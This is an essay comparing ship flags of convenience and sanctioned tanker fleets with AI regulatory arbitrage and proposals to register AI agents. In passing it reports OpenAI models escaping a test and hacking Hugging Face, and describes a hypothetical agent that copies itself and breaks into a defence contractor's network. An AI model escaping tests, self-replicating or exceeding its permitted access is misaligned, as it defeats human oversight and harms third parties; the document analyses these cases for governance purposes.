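| Liberia | 38 | 95 | White |
| Gabon | 31 | 25 | Not listed |
| Marshall Islands | 4 | 70 | White |
| Malta | 1 | 50 | White |

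Brunila concludes that the fleet has moved from the classic open registries to countries such as Cameroon, Sierra Leone and Oman, with Panama as a large exception. The broad pattern is convincing, but the data has no dates and does not list a ship's past flags in order. A tanker that left Malta in an ordinary sale ten years ago therefore looks the same as one that left because of sanctions. Some ships also have several current flags in the database, although a ship can legally have only one. Because every ship in the sample is under sanctions, the study cannot show how many of Malta's former ships moved to reputable registries.

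Brunila also tested whether particular flags attract older or larger ships, and found few clear differences. The fleet as a whole is old, though, averaging 20.6 years against roughly 13 for tankers worldwide.

The last column shows that port inspections detect little. Sierra Leone is one of the main destinations for sanctioned tankers, yet its detention rate in Paris MoU ports is 5.8 per cent, slightly lower than Panama's. Gabon's ships had too few inspections for a ranking. A tanker carrying Russian crude to India has no reason to stop in Rotterdam, so the threat of detention or a ban there means little to its owner.

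Even if a registry expels a ship, another may accept it, and RUSI notes that port authorities cannot prevent this. They have more power over a ship flying a false flag than over one genuinely registered in a country with lax oversight. Estonia detained the tanker *Kiwala* in April 2025 after finding that Djibouti, whose flag it flew, had no record of it.

### Proposals to reform ship registration

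Several proposals would put more conditions on entering port. Tono's *Flags of Convenience Part Two* proposes a global register linking each ship to its real owners, which port authorities would check before letting the ship in. The US Federal Maritime Commission opened an investigation into foreign flagging practices in May 2025, and can charge ships up to $1 million per voyage or limit their visits. Both measures could expose smugglers who need American or European customers, but they do little about tankers that avoid American and European ports.

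RUSI proposes putting pressure on the registries through FATF, the anti-money-laundering body whose country lists also served as a model for the IAIO. FATF's evaluators would examine whether a country checks shipowners' identities, sanctions links and insurance, and whether it supervises private registries run from its territory. The supervision test would apply to the United Arab Emirates as well as Gabon. In 2024 a FATF regional body made a similar assessment, finding the Marshall Islands' registry well regulated and Nauru's oversight insufficient. However, FATF's rules cover UN sanctions, such as those on North Korea, while the sanctions on Russian oil come from Western governments. A registry could therefore identify a tanker's owner and still register the tanker without breaking a FATF rule.

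The IMO is working on guidelines for ship registration, but they will not be mandatory, according to UNCTAD's *Review of maritime transport 2025* (2025). A more forceful idea is to read *Saiga (No 2)* as protecting only the validity of a registration, so that other states might still refuse to respect the exclusive jurisdiction of a flag state that plainly does not intend to control its ships. The main advantage of this reading is that it would reach ships that never enter port. It would also let powerful navies decide which flags to respect, and Russia has already sent a fighter jet to escort one tanker.

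### How far AI law reaches

Nussbaum's inference from ships to software depends on why ships escape regulation. Governments can follow a shadow fleet tanker by satellite through the Baltic, but they have no right to board it on the high seas, where the flag state has exclusive jurisdiction. No such rule protects an AI company. If a developer incorporated in El Salvador sells a chatbot in France, French and EU law can apply to the sale.

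The EU AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. In *Global AI Governance Overview*, Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh (2026) think OpenAI would lose access to EU customers if it trained a model on a pirate website in Ukraine. This is somewhat overstated, because the rule against training on such sites comes from a voluntary code of practice, but the Act's own duties are binding. Those duties also apply in Estonia, so it is an odd choice for the Human Progress list except as a place to pay less tax.

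Moving its head office from California to Nevada would not obviously help a developer avoid California's frontier AI law, SB 53, either, since the law's threshold depends on computing power, not on where a developer incorporates. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that all cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. These three large states have so far done the opposite of what Nussbaum expected, which was that American states would undercut each other on AI as Delaware and South Dakota do on company and trust law.

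A company may not need to move to get weaker rules for most of its business. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a dispute about this. One side argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write the risk assessments and disclosures only for European regulators. The other argues that customers elsewhere benefit too, because the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself and building a separate model for each market would cost too much. Each side seems right about some measures. Safety training changes the model for everyone, while a developer can switch an output filter on or off by country.

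These laws can't reach developers who don't need the market. Someone who publishes a model's weights anonymously, or sells only to customers in countries without such laws, has little to fear from EU regulators, just as a tanker bound for India has little to fear from a Dutch inspector. In Nussbaum's election example, the country holding the election could prosecute the party that bought the misinformation, but would struggle to punish the company in Bermuda. His argument is therefore stronger for developers of small, cheap models than for frontier developers, who need expensive chips and many paying customers.

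### Where AI companies have actually moved

*The AI Governance Arbitrage*, by the rector of the United Nations University, warns that developers who find safety audits too burdensome might move somewhere with laxer rules, but it names no company that has done so. No clear case of an AI developer relocating to escape safety rules has come to light in 2025 or 2026.

The best-known move, by the Chinese AI-agent start-up Manus, had a different cause. Manus raised $75 million in 2025 in a round led by the American investor Benchmark, then closed its Chinese offices and moved to Singapore. China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) says that incorporating there let its parent company get around US restrictions on investing in Chinese AI firms. Meta later bought Manus for more than $2 billion.

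Moving to Singapore did not free Manus from the Chinese government's control. In April 2026 Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase, and in August Manus announced that it would become independent again, according to AsiaOne's *AI startup Manus to resume independent operations as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). Singapore did not object. One of its ministers said that a company's home government decides whether it may leave, as China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026) reports. By October Manus had raised more than $500 million from investors including the Chinese technology company Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) (the title is in Singapore dollars). Investment controls drove Manus's move out of China and also undid the sale. If a ship had changed flags in the same way,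 its old flag state would have found it much harder to exercise authority over it.

Another company moved towards stricter rules. Langdock, a German AI start-up with an American parent company, spent millions to bring its legal headquarters to Germany, according to Euronews' *German AI start-up spends millions to move parent company from the US* (2026). It wants to become a "European hyperscaler", so the motive seems to have been commercial. The move probably barely changed its duties under the AI Act, which would cover its European sales anyway.

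The large American developers have stayed in the United States and lobbied. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, after its models escaped a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). Two months later Anthropic told the governor that the state should be able to ask courts to block dangerous models (Stanciuc, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*, 2026). Companies planning to leave would be unlikely to ask for stricter rules, although a large developer can also gain from rules that burden its rivals.

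Still, regulation has given developers little reason to move. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues examined, which exclude the United States and China, only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions are in binding law. None of these jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Even complying with SB 53's duties to publish, report and protect whistleblowers costs little compared with moving a laboratory.

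California may soon provide a harder test of whether developers will move to avoid regulation. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Governor Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors inside the companies and kill switches. If the state applies such requirements only to models trained in California, a developer could avoid them by training in Texas. If it applies them to any frontier model offered to Californians, the developer would also have to give up its customers in California.

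## Registering AI agents as ships are registered

An AI agent takes a general instruction, makes a plan and carries it out, for instance by sending emails, signing contracts or running code. The people it deals with may not know who sent it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 turned out to be OpenAI's, but Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn that others may be harder to trace. A criminal could hide their connection to an agent, or an agent could run on poorly monitored machines with nobody controlling it. Several legal scholars therefore propose registering agents, so that their victims can find a person or company to hold responsible.

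### Why agents are hard to identify

An AI agent has no fixed body like a tanker's hull, which stays the same when the ship's name, owner and flag change. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an agent to improve a slow internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later the FBI comes to the user's home because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the models involved no longer exist. An agent calling itself a version of Claude approved one of the connections, and nobody admits to having run that agent.

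Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. Thin identity links an act to the human who may have to answer for it, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identity picks out the agent itself, meaning the set of copies and helpers that pursue the same goals, so that a penalty falls on the right one. They compare agents to identical twins, one of whom is blamed for whatever either does. Punishment won't deter the other twin if she doesn't care about her sister.

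Ship registration only has to solve the thin problem of linking a ship to its owner, because only the owner can respond to penalties. Arbel and colleagues think registering AI agents has to do more, because an owner cannot watch every decision an agent makes.

Shruti Rajagopalan's paper, which Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* introduces, focuses on identifying who built and deployed an AI agent. She distinguishes three cases: one firm does both, a known developer supplies the agent to a known deployer, or neither can be identified. She tests five legal doctrines, from agency law to strict liability, and finds that each fails in the third case because there is no one to hold liable.

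Existing AI registers describe products and don't show who sent a particular agent. China registers algorithms and chatbots, and EU law includes a registration duty for providers of some high-risk AI systems, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes.

### Four proposals for a register

The main proposals differ most in whether registration is compulsory and in whether the agent gets a legal status of its own.

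| Proposal | What goes on the register | Who answers for harm | What registration costs or confers | How it is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield | The agent, under a public identity | The user, the developer or the agent, as legislators decide | Permission to do business | Businesses must check registration, and the state can revoke it |
| Werbach | The agent, at one of three levels | The deployer, with a bond at the top level | Legal protections from the middle level up | Registration is voluntary, and courts can remove the protections |
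| Arbel and colleagues | A company that people own and AIs run | The company, and sometimes its owners | Limited liability, in return for disclosing the owners | Businesses must eventually refuse unregistered agents |
| Rajagopalan | The agent, with a traceable history | An identifiable human or firm | Proof of ability to pay | Authorities can suspend the activity |

*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) starts from company registration. A company must give the state an address for court papers, so a plaintiff can sue it without tracking down its shareholders. Agents would need a similar public record. A private register could settle disputes among its own members, but it couldn't bind an outsider whom an agent had harmed.

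Her later article with Hendrycks and Wu describes a lighter scheme that needs no new law. A third-party registry gives the agent a pseudonymous number, like a licence plate, and reveals the person behind the agent when a legal process requires it. A business can check the number, ask for more details or ignore the system. This scheme protects privacy and would be easier to start, but it is much weaker than Hadfield's own proposal, because revoking a registration won't stop an agent if businesses are free to ignore the register.

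*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) relies on incentives to get agents registered. Its basic tier gives the agent a unique identifier. The standard tier records the agent's function, responsible deployer, access to data and degree of autonomy, and offers legal protections in return. For full registration, the deployer must post a surety bond, which guarantees money for claims, and adopt a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read. Werbach expects these records to let insurers price an agent's risk, so that the system can sustain itself without a government mandate. The system would probably attract careful companies, but a fraudster has little use for limited liability and could stay out.

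The company in the third proposal is an "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation, which can own property, make contracts and appear in court. Arbel and colleagues expect this to solve the thick identity problem without anyone looking inside the software. An AI needs money and computing power for almost any goal, and under their plan it would hold both through the A-corp. The AI in charge therefore has a reason to keep control away from AIs with different goals, which might waste the company's resources or expose it to lawsuits. A-corps that choose badly run out of money. This reasoning is plausible for long-lived businesses, but an agent set up for a single fraud has no future income to protect.

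Rajagopalan rejects legal personhood as the starting point. She argues that for two thousand years, nonhuman legal persons such as corporations and Hindu idols have acted through human officeholders whom a court could question or replace. Legal personhood alone would give a plaintiff an AI agent to name in a lawsuit, but no representative or assets behind it. The A-corp has assets and human owners but no human managers, so part of her objection still applies.

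She draws her alternative from the rules for ships, aircraft, drones, driverless cars and motor carriers. It has six layers. On the tanker bound for Rotterdam, registration would correspond roughly to the Liberian register, identification to the permanent IMO number on the hull, verification to the surveys, financial responsibility to the compulsory oil-spill insurance, lifecycle traceability to the record of past names and flags that the ship carries, and suspension to detention in port.

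### A fraud under the A-corp scheme

Suppose a woman in Texas forms an A-corp in Delaware to sell second-hand cameras. Under the procedure Arbel and colleagues describe, the register records her as the owner, gives the company a number and stores its public key. An AI manager gets the matching private key, a secret code for signing the company's transactions. Anyone can check a signature against the public key, and the law treats whatever the manager signs as an act of the company.

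The manager starts a sales agent and gives it a token that permits sales of up to €1,000 until the end of the month. The agent offers a customer in Munich a camera for €900. Her payment firm checks the token against the register in a fraction of a second and releases the money. There is no camera, and by the time she complains the sales agent no longer exists.

Even after the agent is gone, the signed sale identifies the token, the token leads back to the manager's key, and the register links that key to the company and its owner. The company cannot argue that the sales agent exceeded its instructions, because the agent is not legally a separate actor. The owner normally loses no more than her stake, though a court could hold her personally liable if she ordered the fraud or left the company with too little money to meet claims. The state can also confiscate the company's assets and dissolve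 it.

Hadfield's off-switch, in which an authority revokes an AI agent's registration, would work faster than a lawsuit because every business that checked the register would refuse the agent's next transaction.

Because the customer is in Germany, the German authorities must be able to rely on Delaware's register. Arbel and colleagues propose mutual recognition, under which countries would accept each other's A-corps if they met minimum standards. They cite international banking rules and the Hague conventions as models, but say little about registries that promise to meet the standards and fail to do so.

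The record of ships suggests what could go wrong if the owner had chosen such a registry. The payment firm's check would still succeed, because a valid signature proves only that the registry issued the key, not that it checked the owner. Tracing would end at the registry if it had recorded a stand-in as the owner or ignored a request from a German court. Even if the registry revoked the registration, the owner could form another company that afternoon and give it the same software. The agent could then return with no visible connection to its past, whereas the Sovcomflot tankers that Gabon took in after Liberia removed them were recognizably the same ships.

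### Competition between registries

A registry funded by fees has a financial reason not to vet applicants closely. At a hypothetical fee of $20, a country that registers five million agents a year would earn $100 million, and it would lose $50 million of that if stricter checks deterred half the applicants. Most of the people harmed by poorly vetted agents would live in other countries. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who has argued for a ban on businesses run by algorithms, worries that such businesses would move to the least regulated jurisdictions.

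The Marshall Islands registers ships and, under a 2022 law, also lets decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) register as limited liability companies. Members govern a DAO through software, usually by voting on a blockchain. Registering DAOs doesn't make the country a likely haven for rogue AI agents, but its good shipping record is weak evidence of how it would supervise DAOs. That record depends partly on port inspections, and DAOs face no equivalent inspection when they do business abroad.

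Wyoming and Tennessee have DAO laws too, and Arbel and colleagues cite them as evidence that the A-corp would be a modest step. Matt Blaszczyk's 2024 article on the competition for DAOs is subtitled "A Race Without a Cause", which seems apt for Wyoming, whose law lets a DAO be treated as a limited liability company, a form that already existed. Competition for agents could be fiercer. Many DAOs operate without registering anywhere, but if large markets barred unregistered agents, every agent trading there would need a registration, just as every ship needs a flag, and that would create customers for lax registries as well as strict ones.

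Governments have begun to propose such legal forms. Argentina's government sent Congress a bill in May 2026 for companies run entirely by AI agents, and Delaware introduced a proposal for an "Artificial Intelligence Company" in July. The Argentine bill would make a company pay for harm that its agents cause and require the word "Automatizada" in its name. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, by the three A-corp authors, objects that the bill lacks a registry, keys and disclosure of owners, so a victim might never learn which company to sue.

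Other legislatures are moving in the opposite direction. Idaho and Utah have declared that AI is not a legal person, according to *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026). These laws would not necessarily exclude an Argentine automated company, since the legal person is the company and not the AI that runs it. But they suggest that mutual recognition will be hard to negotiate.

### Refusing unregistered agents

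Arbel and colleagues reply to LoPucki that a government can make registration a condition of access to its market or to computing power, wherever the agent comes from. Hadfield similarly argues that foreign developers would have to register their AI models if their business customers faced penalties for using unregistered ones. She also wants businesses to check that agents are registered, so her argument should apply to agents too.

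These checks would probably stop many ordinary frauds. The Munich customer's payment firm could lose its licence, so it would refuse an unregistered agent if the law required it to. But Arbel and colleagues concede that some businesses want anonymity themselves, and that others would rather not check whom they are dealing with. Someone hit by an AI-driven vehicle has no chance to check beforehand whether the AI is registered.

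Strict rules could also push agents towards cryptocurrency, which Hadfield and colleagues consider especially dangerous because it has no identity checks and no way to reverse a payment. They suggest that developers train agents not to use it without human authorization. A criminal can get around this by downloading an open model and removing that training. If the model runs on the criminal's own computer, no seller of computing power can refuse to run it.

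Refusing unregistered agents does not keep out agents that a careless registry has validly registered. The shipping analogy suggests ranking registries as the Paris MoU ranks flags, which goes further than the minimum standards in the A-corp plan. But a ranking based on the share of bad agents would be easy to manipulate, because agents, unlike ships, can be copied. If 50 of a registry's 1,000 agents commit fraud, its rate is 5 per cent. By registering 9,000 idle copies, the registry could cut its rate to 0.5 per cent with all 50 fraudulent agents still registered.

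Website certificates are a more encouraging precedent. Arbel and colleagues compare their register to these certificates, which let a browser confirm a website's identity. In 2011 hackers obtained false certificates from DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer. The main browser makers stopped accepting its certificates, and it went bankrupt within weeks. Payment networks could similarly stop accepting registrations from a bad registry. This would hurt the registry's honest customers and give a few companies a great deal of power, but it wouldn't require a treaty.

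### Treating agents as stateless ships

One could go further and treat an unregistered agent as the law of the sea treats a stateless ship. This is an inference from the analogy, not part of the A-corp plan or Hadfield's. Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets a warship board a merchant ship on the high seas that it reasonably suspects is stateless. Under Article 92, a ship that switches between two flags for convenience may also count as stateless. By analogy, an agent that showed different registrations to different customers would lose the benefit of both.

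At sea, this right is an exception to the flag state's exclusive jurisdiction. Germany does not need such an exception to prosecute a fraud against a customer in Munich, but its police cannot enter another country to switch off the server running the agent. A stateless tanker in mid-ocean has no government to protect it, whereas a server is in some country's territory. If that country refuses to help, calling the agent stateless changes very little.

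Withholding legal benefits is more practical, and the A-corp plan already does this. An agent outside an A-corp could not own property or enforce a contract, so a legitimate supplier would have good reason not to deal with it.

### Human masters for autonomous ships

Ships are becoming more automated, and the IMO has responded by insisting on a human master. Its code for autonomous cargo ships took effect on 1 July 2026. Neves da Luz explains in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* that the master may work from a control centre on land unless there are people on board. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any moment, and each needs enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

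The code also tries to ensure that the master can actually intervene. An override should be simple, immediately available and independent of the system it overrides. The ship should keep records for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct the automated decisions. The code is not mandatory and does not settle legal liability. The IMO plans to adopt a binding version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032.

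Neves da Luz worries mainly about a master who has responsibility but lacks the information or time to exercise it. In *Is the Captain a Code?*, Bouyayachen applies a similar concern to flag states and argues that the "genuine link" between a ship and its flag should include the state's capacity to audit the ship's software, so a captain on paper would not be enough. This would make the term less vague, but *Saiga (No 2)* would still make it hard for another country to reject a registration because the link was missing.

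The requirement for a human master is harder for agents to meet. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers that work whether an agent exists for 20 milliseconds or 20 years, and nobody can take command of an agent that lasts 20 milliseconds. A person could supervise the camera business as a whole and stop it when complaints arrived, but could not approve each act of each copy. The A-corp plan accepts this limit, while the IMO code assumes that someone can step in.

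A court can also arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim, even if the owner is hiding behind a chain of companies. But seizing one copy of an agent recovers nothing and leaves the other copies running. A victim would have to seek compensation from assets that the owner cannot copy, such as the A-corp's bank balance or the bond in Werbach's top tier.
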